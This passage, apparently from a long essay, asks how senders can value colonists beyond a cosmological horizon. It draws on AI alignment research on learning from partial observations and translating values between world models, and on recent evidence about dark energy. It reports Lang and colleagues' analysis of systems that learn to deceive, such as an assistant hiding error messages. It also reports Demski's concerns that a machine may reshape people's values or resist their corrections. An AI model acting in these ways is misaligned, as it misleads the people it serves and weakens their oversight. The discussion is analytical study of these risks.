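For agents of this kind, she proves that regret shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient. She assumes finitely many states and actions, experiments of bounded average length, and no traps, meaning mistakes from which the agent can never recover. The agent also observes which state it is in, though it may not know how valuable that state is. For example, a robot whose job is to sort balls by weight may be able to tell gold balls from silver ones without yet knowing which metal is heavier.

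The colonists fail Kosoy's test once the ship is out of contact. No experiment on Earth can then distinguish happy colonists from miserable ones, so her restricted reward functions must treat both cases alike. Kosoy compares rewards that fail the test to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to how the world behaves. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the colonists' condition makes a difference to the colonists themselves. It could also make a difference to the sender, who could join the crew before launch and find out how the colony fares. But the sender could not then come back, and Kosoy's guarantee about regret excludes irreversible choices.

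She acknowledges that her restriction conflicts with some reasonable goals. For example, a bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its own body to save the person it protects. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it dies, all states after its death look alike to it, so it cannot prefer the ones in which the person lives. The senders are in a similar position because the colony's whole history will take place after their last news of it, and probably after their deaths.

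Kosoy considers allowing different rewards for states that look the same. The robot can then value the person's survival, and the senders can value the colonists. The drawback is that nobody can prove such an agent will learn to do well. Another solution is to let the agent consult an advisor about choices it cannot undo, which would lead it to do what is best according to the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy thinks this could restore some guarantees but leaves the proof for later. For the colony, it would only pass the problem to the advisor, since an advisor on Earth cannot observe the colonists any better than the senders can.

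Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the agent's history and the state. The table V is an example. She warns that one can easily invent such a reward to make any given behaviour optimal. Anyone who defends the table therefore needs a reason to prefer the entry 75 to another number. Here, the reason is that a flourishing colony is worth 100 and has a 0.9 chance of existing.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) provides a general framework for agents that observe their rewards only some of the time. A common way to make an agent explore is to have it assume the best about untried options, so that it tries them and corrects its estimates. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) points out that this can fail when rewards are unobservable. For example, if the senders assumed model A because it was the most attractive,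 they would keep launching ships even if model C were true, losing 60 units each time, because they would never observe the loss.

### When somebody else acts on the senders' values

The proof that V can replace U relied on the assumption that whoever acts knows only the history, but the crew know more. Suppose that Earth rewards them according to the table, which gives 75 for a launch followed by normal pulses. Halfway through the voyage, they discover a fault in the farm equipment that will cause a famine after the crossing. Repairing it changes nothing that Earth will see, so it is worth nothing according to the table, even though it is worth up to 150 units according to the utility function behind the table, the difference between flourishing and misery.

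*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation for AI systems that learn from human feedback. In the standard method, a person compares two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce whatever the person prefers. If the person sees only part of what happened, the system learns to produce behaviour that looks good. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that fails to install some software can hide the error messages, and a user who sees a clean log may think nothing went wrong.

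Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where each state of the world produces one definite observation. A policy that looks best without being best must do at least one of two things, compared with a policy that is best without looking best. It may lead the person to overestimate its results more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may give up real value to make the person underestimate its results less, which they call overjustification. The gap between looking best and being best disappears if the person knows exactly which policy the system follows and how the world works, because that person could give correct feedback by calculating what the policy will achieve, without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, and it is the one in which the substitution would also be harmless for the crew.

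Lang and colleagues also ask how much an outsider could learn about a person's values from such comparisons. They assume that the outsider has unlimited data and knows what the person believes after each observation. They also assume that the person picks the better option more reliably when the difference in expected value is greater, so the frequency of each choice reveals the size of the difference. Let G be the list of values that the person gives to each possible course of events, and let **B** be the matrix of the person's beliefs, with one row of probabilities for each observation. The choices depend only on the averages **B**·G. They therefore leave undetermined anything that can be added to G without changing these averages, provided that it could come from giving values to individual states and adding them up. Lang and colleagues call this the ambiguity, and prove that the choices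 determine G up to a constant exactly when there is no ambiguity.

In model A, the senders' choice between launching and staying shows only that 0.9·f + 0.1·m = 85, where f is the value of a flourishing colony and m the value of a miserable one. The true values, f = 100 and m = −50, satisfy this equation, but so do f = 50 and m = 400. A machine that learned the senders' values from this choice alone might settle on the second pair and, if sent with the colonists, try to make them miserable.

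The ambiguity does not always remain. In the example with the hidden error messages, it allows values that reward hiding errors. In another example, where an assistant can clutter the log with unnecessary detail, the comparisons determine the values completely. Lang and colleagues tested two cases of each example with simulated people. Learning that accounted for the person's limited view found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard learning found it in none. They regard one of the three successes as luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that case.

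The senders can remove the ambiguity by making more choices before launch. If they also compare ships with the better seal, their choices reveal that 0.99·f + 0.01·m = 98.5. The two equations together have only one solution, f = 100 and m = −50. The senders' behaviour can therefore reveal how they value outcomes they will never observe, but only if some choice can make those outcomes more or less likely. *The Pointers Problem* notes that people's choices reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of those they cannot affect. A galaxy outside the affectable universe adds the same amount to the value of every option, so its value is part of the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

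Even where the equations have one solution, an outsider has to know the senders' world model to write them down. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about a person's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, but how small depends on how clearly the available choices separate the outcomes, and the choices here separate them poorly. Suppose the outsider thinks the senders gave the ordinary ship a 0.8 chance of success instead of 0.9, and gets everything else right. The solution then becomes f ≈ 99 and m ≈ 28, and the outsider concludes that the senders would rather found a miserable colony than none.

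## Whether the value survives a change of world model

The outsider in that example got the odds wrong but still thought about the colony in the senders' terms, as a place where people flourish or suffer. A better physical theory might not use those terms. Physicists have already replaced the atoms of classical mechanics with quantum fields, and later theories may use variables nobody has thought of yet. If the senders' utility function takes "the colonists are happy" as an input and the new theory has no such variable, somebody has to work out what the function now applies to. The same problem arises if the senders hand the project to a machine with a different world model.

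### Values that take unobserved things as inputs

The AI researcher John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He holds that people care about how others really fare, not about their own estimates of it. But the things they care about, such as people, trees and happiness, belong to their world models, and people cared about them long before anyone knew of quantum fields. A machine acting for someone can plan with that person's model, but then it inherits the person's mistakes. If it instead plans with a better model of its own, the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined.

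Wentworth also explains how somebody can value people they will never meet or even think about. A world model can work like a computer program that fills in details only on request, so a small brain can represent a very large world. If a person's utility is a sum of terms, one for each individual, and a choice affects only one individual, the person has to compare only that individual's term across the options. The senders can therefore care about a billion colonists while thinking only about the seals and the seed stock.

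In a later comment on the essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would want the names to be there, but if somebody removed the plaque at the last minute, we might never find out. Expected utility theory requires an agent to estimate its utility, but not to ever learn the true value.

### Ghosts and colonists

Wentworth gives concern for the happiness of ghosts as an example of a value that fails to refer to anything. If there are no ghosts, a machine meant to help with this has nothing to act on. Nobody on Earth will observe the distant colonists either, which raises the question of whether concern for them fails in the same way.

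People add ghosts to a world model to explain things that happen at home, such as footsteps in an empty attic. Once a better model explains the footsteps by old floorboards, nothing else in it implies that ghosts exist. We infer the colonists' existence from the launch and general laws, not from an observation that they are needed to explain. A better physics still has to account for the records of the launch and describe human beings, since many of them live on Earth.

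Wentworth points out that even an alien with a radically different world model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. People form the same kind of pattern, but ghosts do not, because there are none to study. A doctor who studies hunger on Earth learns something about hunger in the colony if the same laws hold there.

The difference between the colonists and ghosts depends on which world model is right. In model B of the worked example, where matter vanishes at the crossing, the colonists are like ghosts because the senders have a clear concept of them but nothing in the world matches it. If a well-tested theory implied that ghosts existed, we would have as much reason to care about their happiness as about the colonists' happiness.

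Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, discusses the reply that a mistaken belief in ghosts does no harm because there are no ghosts to be unhappy. He imagines a society that justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep all these rules and drop the explanation. They could give up everything the ghosts had justified and keep only simpler goods, such as physical pleasure and dancing. Or they could try to work out which rules they would have come to value anyway. Demski thinks they would not trust their first reaction and would need philosophical help.

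A civilisation that had spent a thousand years building colony ships would face a similar choice if it discovered that matter vanishes at the horizon. It could keep building them out of habit, conclude that the effort had been worthless, or ask what it had valued in the colonists and look for that in people within reach. The discovery would not settle which response was right.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

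*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the best-known early attempt to avoid the need for such reflection by using a mechanical procedure. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its world model and its goal no longer makes sense in the new one. De Blanc notes that an agent could avoid such crises by valuing only its own observations, which it can describe in any model. He rejects this because the builders of an agent care about its effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

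His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, with one table for each action, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observation probabilities. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way. He chooses them to minimise

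Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over actions and D measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. The total is low when each model can simulate the other. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states to which φ assigns it.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a map that matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation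 for large models.

The colony is a harder test than the corridor, and de Blanc did not consider a case like it. Suppose the senders' model has one state in which pulses arrive, followed by flourishing with probability 0.9 or misery with probability 0.1. Both fates last forever and look dark from home. A new physical theory then reverses these probabilities. De Blanc's method deliberately ignores the names of states and compares only their structure, so it matches the likelier fate in the new model with the likelier fate in the old one. This maps misery onto flourishing and gets a perfect score of 0. The senders would still value a launch at +75, although by their own values it would now be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) − 10 = −45.

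The method can tell apart two fates that look alike from home only if they develop differently. For example, if miserable colonies die out within a century and flourishing ones don't, the transition tables differ, and the search can use that difference. This works only to the extent that both models agree about these hidden dynamics.

It also has no way to report that a concept has lost its object. Suppose that the senders adopt model B, which has just two states after launch, "pulses" and "vanished". The map still has to assign "vanished" to some mixture of flourishing and misery, because the old model has no other state for a ship that has gone dark. If p is the share of flourishing in the mixture, the only part of the total that depends on p is

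−1.9·log p − 1.1·log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The translated value of an empty region is then 0.63 × 100 + 0.37 × (−50), or about 45, so the senders would think it worthwhile to launch people into oblivion. Demski makes a similar complaint about translation in general. When no good translation exists, he would like the procedure to fail gracefully instead of settling for the best available match.

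In a review published with Wentworth's essay, Kosoy suggests instead that the agent start with one fixed model that defines what its rewards refer to but leaves many probabilities unspecified. Every hypothesis the agent considers must be a more detailed version of this model and include a map back to it. Nobody then has to search for a map later, so there is no risk that a search will swap the two fates. But whoever writes the hypotheses must supply the right maps, and the fixed model must already include a state in which the colonists no longer exist. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

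### A theorem about which concepts translate

Instead of looking for the best translation, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that a translation exists. Their agents, Alice and Bob, have different models of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. The theorem uses three conditions:

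- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent variable is known, so the latent explains everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: Alice's latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If the first two conditions hold, Alice has her guarantee for every latent Bob could use if and only if the third also holds. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is nearly a natural latent. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one portion from those in a distant portion.

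The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Alice's latent, and so always equal each other. Bob must also accept that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because he and Alice agree about the observables. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

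For the converse, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, it can't vary with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, as redundancy requires.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately. If each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits, plus any error in his mediation. In their example, somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

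### The ship's departure and the colony's fate

The following application to colony ships is not Wentworth and Lorell's. Let X₁ be the shipyard's log and X₂ an observatory's record of the pulses. Either record alone shows that the ship left. A rival model whose latents explain why the two records agree must therefore contain the departure in some form, however strange its variables. "The ship left" need not explain everything the records have in common, such as the launch date, because the first half of the proof requires only Bob's latent to mediate. So the senders' belief that they sent somebody will survive any change of physics that still explains their records.

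The colony's fate is different. Suppose that Alice's latent has the values "no launch", "flourishing" and "misery", and that the launch is all that connects the two records. Her latent then satisfies mediation but not redundancy. With a 0.9 chance of flourishing, a record of the launch leaves

−0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about the colony's fate, and no other record at home can reduce it. The approximate theorem then limits the uncertainty that remains in translation to 0.94 bits, which is no help, because there were only 0.47 bits to begin with. Better engineering does not change this. With the improved seal, which raises the chance of flourishing to 0.99, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits and the limit to 0.16, which is still twice as much.

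The converse half of the proof gives a rival model that leaves the colony out. Bob can use the shipyard's log as his only latent. The log accounts for everything the home records have in common, and Bob's model makes the same predictions about those records as Alice's, but nobody could use it to find out how the colonists are doing.

The strict form of redundancy is important here. In an introduction to the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say that one of their earlier papers used a "stochastic" version, which gave less satisfying guarantees. That version requires only that each observable be as informative about the latent as both together. The colony's fate meets this weaker requirement because the log and the pulses each leave the same 0.9 chance of flourishing, even though neither contains any information about what happened.

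Records inside the colony would do better. Let X₁ now be a harvest ledger and X₂ a hospital register. If each shows whether the colonists are flourishing, and the two have nothing else in common, then the colonists' flourishing is a natural latent over these records. The theorem then guarantees that it translates between any two agents who agree about what the records will contain. One physicist might describe the colony's wheat as particles and another as excitations of a field, but the colonists' flourishing translates from one theory to the other if both physicists assign the same probabilities to the contents of the two records, such as 0.9 to good harvests.

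Senders who accept different models in the worked example do not agree in this way. In model A, the ledger shows good harvests with probability 0.9. In model B there is no ledger, and in model C the ledger always shows hunger. The theorem does not resolve disagreements about what happens beyond the horizon, and nobody at home will ever read the ledger to settle them. Concern for the colonists can therefore survive a complete change in the vocabulary of physics, but it would have no object under a new theory in which the colonists do not exist.

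### What shared laws can do without a guarantee

Most concepts survive a change of world model, though nothing guarantees that they will. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out most of the things a word might mean before hearing it. Researchers have also found interpretable structure inside artificial neural networks, and have successfully merged different networks, which suggests that the networks had developed similar internal concepts.

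The senders can use this kind of agreement without any records from the colony. They learned what hunger is from people at home, where a face, a doctor's notes and an empty cupboard are all signs of it. A new physics that describes people at home must have some way to represent hunger. The theorem shows that it must also include the ship's departure. If it applies the same laws to the ship after the crossing as before, it describes hungry or well-fed colonists in terms the senders can translate. They still won't know whether the colonists are hungry, but they can work out the odds and act on them.

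The theorem doesn't rule out a rival theory that agrees with all this inside the horizon and differs only beyond it. But a change of variables gives the senders no new reason to believe in such exceptions.

A more serious worry is that happiness may not correspond to a single underlying quantity as neatly as temperature does. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single underlying condition but many psychologists think is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. We posit latent variables when they fit the data, shorten the description or speed up the calculation. These are good reasons to use a variable, but valuing particular states of it also seems to commit us to its existence. If flourishing is only a convenient variable, a better psychology might divide it into twenty interacting ones and leave the senders unsure what they had wanted for the colonists. They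 would be equally unsure what they wanted for their neighbours, so the worry gives them no reason to care less about the colonists in particular.

### Trusting a helper with a better model

Suppose the senders put a machine on board to look after the colonists, and its model contains the twenty variables but nothing called "flourishing". Demski considers the same problem for a machine that is asked to relieve depression but has no concept of depression. The machine should not try to convince people that they have been cured, and it would do its job badly if it used their cruder model instead of its own. He also doubts that the people it helps have good reason to want the most faithful translation between its model and theirs.

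His alternative is to judge the machine by whether the people it serves can believe, in their own model, that its estimates track the truth about what they care about. The standard is the truth rather than their opinions because a machine could make its estimates match people's opinions by deceiving them. People can also reasonably believe that somebody else's estimates are better than their own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Most of us would trust her judgment of how depressed somebody is over our own, even if we couldn't follow her theory.

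Before launch, the senders can test their machine by asking it which families at home are doing well, checking its answers against everything else they know, and seeing whether it finds things they had missed. This gives them some protection against the error in de Blanc's method, because a machine that confused misery with flourishing would give absurd answers about people the senders can visit. The test can't show that the machine will work as well in the colony, so the senders have to rely on their general knowledge of how such machines behave, as they do for the engines.

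Demski lists further problems that would remain even with a perfect translation. Like the assistant that hid its error messages, a machine may find options that only look good, because people can't inspect a whole world. A machine that is still uncertain about people's values may also have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He suggests, among other things, that the machine should serve the values people held just before they switched it on, because it can no longer influence those. But people may later change their minds, and the machine could resist their corrections. If the machine is on a ship bound beyond the horizon, the senders will lose the power to correct it anyway, because no instruction they send after the crossing can reach it. The colonists could still correct it if the senders have built it to accept their corrections.

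## What physics leaves uncertain about the horizon

Physicists have reasons to question the senders' assumptions that crossing the horizon is final and that space beyond it is a place like any other. The crossing is final only if dark energy keeps driving galaxies apart forever, and there is tentative evidence from recent surveys that it may be weakening. Some quantum gravity theorists also hold that the regions behind and in front of a horizon are the same region described in two ways.

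### The condition for an event horizon

Light leaving Earth now can cover a comoving distance of ∫ c dt/a(t), where a(t) is the scale factor and the integral runs from now to the end of time. An event horizon exists only if this integral is finite. If it is infinite, light sent today eventually reaches every galaxy, and no colony permanently loses contact.

The outcome depends on the equation of state of dark energy, w, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. If w never changes, the density of dark energy falls as a^(−3(1+w)) while space grows, so at w = −1 it does not fall at all. Once dark energy dominates, the expansion rate H is proportional to the square root of this density. Since dt = da/(aH), the integral becomes

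∫ c da/(a²H), which is proportional to ∫ a^((3w−1)/2) da.

This integral stays finite as a grows without limit only if the exponent is below −1, which requires w to be below −1/3. Expansion also accelerates only when w is below −1/3, so for a constant w, a horizon exists exactly when acceleration lasts forever.

The table shows how far light leaving now could travel if w stayed constant for all time. The distances follow from Ord's figures for the present expansion rate and shares of matter and dark energy.

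| Constant value of w | Reach of light leaving now (billion light years) | Reply limit at light speed (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| −1 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 11.8 |
| −0.7 | 30 | 15 |
| −0.5 | 67 | 34 |
| −1/3 or above | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The colony 12 billion light years away can never report back if w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, is −1. It also falls just short if w is −0.8, but it can report back if w is −0.7.

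Ord considers what would follow if the standard model, in which dark energy's equation-of-state parameter w is exactly −1, were wrong. If w is between −1 and −1/3, little changes, because the number of galaxies within reach remains finite. If w is below −1, the scale factor becomes infinite after a finite time. Expansion would then tear apart clusters, galaxies, planets and finally atoms in a Big Rip. Colonists and the people who sent them would lose contact sooner than in the standard model, and both groups would eventually be destroyed.

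If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter were above −1/3, a civilisation could travel as far as it liked. Ord doubts that this would give it unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed by the time ships reach distant regions, and in a large enough universe an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on every side. But he thinks a civilisation might be able to live forever on a finite store of energy, using a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson that requires a growing region of space whose parts stay in contact.

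### Evidence that dark energy is changing

The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which uses 5,000 optical fibres on a telescope in Arizona to map galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a comoving distance of about 500 million light years apart. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler, measuring its apparent size at different redshifts to work out how fast space was expanding at different times.

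In *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), the collaboration used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, which are very bright galactic centres. A cosmological constant fits the DESI distances well on their own. But the fit disagrees slightly, at 2.3σ, with the one that the microwave background requires. (A disagreement of 3σ would arise by chance about once in 370 trials, and physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.) The data agree better if w changes according to

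w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where w₀ is its value today and w_a measures how much it has changed.

How strongly the data favour this formula depends on which supernova sample astronomers add. Type Ia supernovae are exploding white dwarf stars of nearly uniform brightness, so astronomers can judge their distance from how faint they look. According to *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (2025), DESI and the microwave background together favour a changing w at 3.1σ. Adding the Pantheon+ sample gives 2.8σ, the Union3 sample 3.8σ, and the five-year sample of the Dark Energy Survey 4.2σ. The survey's team later reanalysed its supernovae, which lowered the last figure to 3.2σ.

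More data have not brought the result much closer to 5σ. In July, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) added measurements of distant hydrogen gas and found 2.7σ with the microwave background, and 3.2σ when supernovae were added. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combined the complete Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the microwave background and found 3.0σ, with w₀ about −0.82 and w_a about −0.63. Leaving out each kind of evidence in turn gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, and the best fit always had w above −1 today and lower in the past.

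An error or a fluke in a single measurement could also explain much of the signal. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives $w_0w_a$ Tension* (2026) tested how well each model predicts data held back from the fit. Among the galaxy distances, the preference for a changing w came entirely from the measurement of one group of luminous red galaxies. Supernovae alone showed very little preference. This doesn't contradict Abbott and colleagues, who tested how well the models fit all the data, but it is a reason to wait before concluding that w changes.

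AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026) reports that, if w is assumed to be constant, the Dark Energy Survey and other data give w = −0.981, with an uncertainty of about 0.02, which is consistent with a cosmological constant. A w that was below −1 in the past and is above it now could also produce this result, because a single value fitted to the whole period would come out near −1.

Astronomers interpret this evidence differently. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, and mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch". DESI has since finished its five-year map of 47 million galaxies and quasars. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) reports that the first papers on the full data should appear by 2027.

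### The dispute over the ages of supernovae

*Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II* (2025), by a team at Yonsei University in Seoul, goes further and argues that the universe is not accelerating at present. Astronomers correct each supernova's brightness for its colour and how quickly it fades, and assume that the age of the exploding star then makes no difference. The team found, at 5.5σ, that supernovae from younger stars are still fainter after these corrections. Distant supernovae come from a time when stars were younger, so astronomers would mistake some of their faintness for distance. After correcting for age and combining all the data, the team found a disagreement of more than 9σ with the standard cosmological model.

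The correction is large enough to matter. The team estimates the effect at about 0.03 magnitudes per billion years of age, and galaxies halfway back to the Big Bang are on average about 6 billion years younger than nearby ones. The total is 0.18 magnitudes, which would make a supernova look about 15 per cent fainter and 9 per cent farther away than it is.

The astronomer Philip Wiseman and colleagues replied in 2026 that the effect is negligible. According to *Still non-accelerating* (Chung, Son and colleagues, 2026), Wiseman's team gave two reasons. First, in a larger combined sample, brightness hardly depends on the age of the host galaxy once astronomers apply the usual correction for the galaxy's mass. Second, the stars that explode are not typical of their galaxies, so the ages of these stars have changed only about a quarter as much over cosmic time as the Yonsei team assumed.

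Chung and colleagues, of the Yonsei team, answered both points. They say the combined sample covers too wide a range of distances, which flattens the trend, and that the correction for mass removes part of the effect because old galaxies tend to be massive. Using only nearby supernovae without that correction, they recovered a slope of 0.034 magnitudes per billion years. On the second point, they note that the bias is the change in the stars' ages multiplied by the change in brightness per year of age. If the ages differ by only a quarter as much, the same observed trend implies about four times the change in brightness per year. Even with the selection effects that Wiseman's team proposed, they still find about 85 per cent of their original correction.

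The second answer works only if the first does. If the trend with galaxy age is close to zero, multiplying it by four still leaves it close to zero. So the dispute depends mainly on whether the correction for mass removes a real error or hides one. Chung and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by comparing only supernovae in young galaxies at every distance. Other astronomers seem largely unconvinced. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, quotes one as saying "we have averted this crisis", and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) also rejects the claim.

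Even if the Yonsei team is right, the colonists may still be permanently out of reach. The event horizon depends on the universe's entire future expansion, so a pause in acceleration now would not remove it if acceleration later resumed and continued forever.

### Why present data cannot fix the infinite future

All these measurements use light that has already reached us, so they cover only values of the scale factor between 0 and 1. The condition for a horizon concerns values above 1. Applying the measurements to that condition means extrapolating a formula, and formulas that give the same results for the past can give completely different results for the future.

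Taken literally, the best fit of Abbott and colleagues (w₀ = −0.82, w_a = −0.63) gives w(a) = −1.45 + 0.63a, which rises without limit as space grows. It would pass −1/3 when space has grown by a factor of about 1.8, roughly 10 billion years from now. Dark energy would then thin out rapidly, matter would dominate again, and light could reach any distance. A colony ship travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach a galaxy 12 billion light years away, and a greeting sent from there would reach Earth about 60 billion years from now.

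Now suppose instead that w has exactly the same history but stays at −0.82 from today on. Light can then cover only about 22.7 billion light years, so the reply limit is about 11.3 billion and the greeting never arrives. The two models give identical predictions for every existing observation, because they differ only after today. (Both results use the same expansion rate and matter share as the table.)

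There is little reason to trust the formula that far into the future. Cosmologists chose it because it is simple and behaves well in the past. The best fit crosses −1, but Abbott and colleagues point out that the simplest models of changing dark energy, which use a single standard field, cannot. So the true behaviour probably differs from the formula, or the signal is spurious. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) compared five formulas for changing dark energy and found that they give similar values for the amount of matter and the present expansion rate. Those values are therefore fairly secure, but the agreement gives little support to any formula's predictions for the distant future.

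Better telescopes will narrow the range of plausible theories without removing this problem. Even if astronomers measure w for the next trillion years and always find −1, dark energy could still decay afterwards, which would make the integral infinite. If they instead watch dark energy fade until they can no longer detect it, a constant too small to measure could still take over later and make the integral finite. They could only infer from physical theory which case holds, just as they could only infer that the colonists exist.

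### The cost for value that depends on contact

Somebody who thinks the colonists matter only if people at home could eventually hear from them also needs this inference to know which colonists matter. The colony 12 billion light years away counts on the literal formula, but not if w stays at −0.82. The colonists could live the same lives in both cases for tens of billions of years, and on this view whether those lives mattered would depend on what dark energy did long after they ended.

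In model A of the worked example, the colony's expected value is 85 and launching costs 10. Let q be the probability that dark energy fades enough for news to return, and assume that fading would not affect the colonists' welfare. A valuer who counts the colony only if news can return values launching at 85q − 10, which is positive when q is above about 12 per cent. A small revision to the estimated distances of one group of red galaxies could move q across that threshold. It is hard to see why a sender should need to know those distances to decide whether the colonists' lives would count.

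The valuer can reply that many things we care about depend on remote facts, such as a parcel whose usefulness depends on whether the roads are open. But closed roads prevent the parcel from benefiting anyone, whereas dark energy only prevents news of the benefit from reaching us.

This difficulty affects people who rely on observers at home. Those who count what the colonists themselves observe can ignore q, because the colonists observe their own lives whatever happens to dark energy. Yudkowsky's argument also still holds, though the colonists might not always remain what he calls an "implied invisible".

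### From black holes to the cosmological horizon

If the horizon is permanent, it is still uncertain whether anything lies beyond it in addition to what the senders can already describe. Ord compares the cosmological horizon to an inside-out black hole, because expansion carries things outward past a point of no return. Physicists who study black holes have taken the comparison further.

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off thermal radiation and slowly evaporate. If someone throws a diary into one, quantum theory implies that its information must eventually come out in the radiation, though thoroughly scrambled. But general relativity implies that the diary crosses the horizon undamaged. The same information would then be in two places, but under quantum theory, an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

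The physicist Leonard Susskind answered that there is only one diary, which two observers describe differently. For an observer who stays outside, the diary never crosses the horizon. Its information spreads over the horizon, heats up and returns in the radiation. For an observer who falls in with the diary, nothing special happens at the horizon. Under this proposal, called complementarity, the two accounts don't conflict because no single observer can compare them. A contradiction appears only if somebody combines them as if they described separate things.

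Susskind supported the idea with an argument from string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. The more briefly one looks at a string, the larger it appears. Gravity slows a falling object's clock as seen from outside, so an outside observer in effect sees the string over ever shorter intervals. For that observer, the string spreads until it covers the whole horizon, while for somebody falling beside it, it stays small.

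Gary Gibbons and Hawking showed in 1977 that the cosmological horizon should have a temperature too. For a horizon at distance R, it is

T = ħc/(2πkR),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With the final distance of 17.3 billion light years, this gives about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. The microwave background is at 2.7 degrees today and keeps cooling as space expands, and Ord estimates that it will take around 1.4 trillion years for the universe to cool to this floor. The horizon also has an entropy proportional to its area, which corresponds to some 10¹²² bits. Physicists who extend complementarity to cosmology take this as the most information that a complete description of one observer's region can contain.

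On that view, the senders should describe the ship as slowing down, reddening and finally merging with the faint heat of the horizon. The crew should describe an ordinary voyage, with Earth ending up as heat on a horizon.

### A single patch and the end of time

Raphael Bousso and colleagues use the single region for a different purpose, to calculate how likely any observation is. In some theories of the early universe, rapid expansion always continues somewhere, so it creates infinitely many galaxies and observers, and theorists need a rule for counting them. One rule counts only what happens inside one causal patch, the region that can ever send a signal to a given path through spacetime.

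An observer can never leave a patch drawn around their own path. Bousso and colleagues instead pick the patch first and then look for observers inside it, some of whom are near the edge and soon leave. Averaged over all patches, every observer has some chance of reaching the edge, which the rule treats as the end of time for that observer. For people like us, the expected time until then is about 5 billion years.

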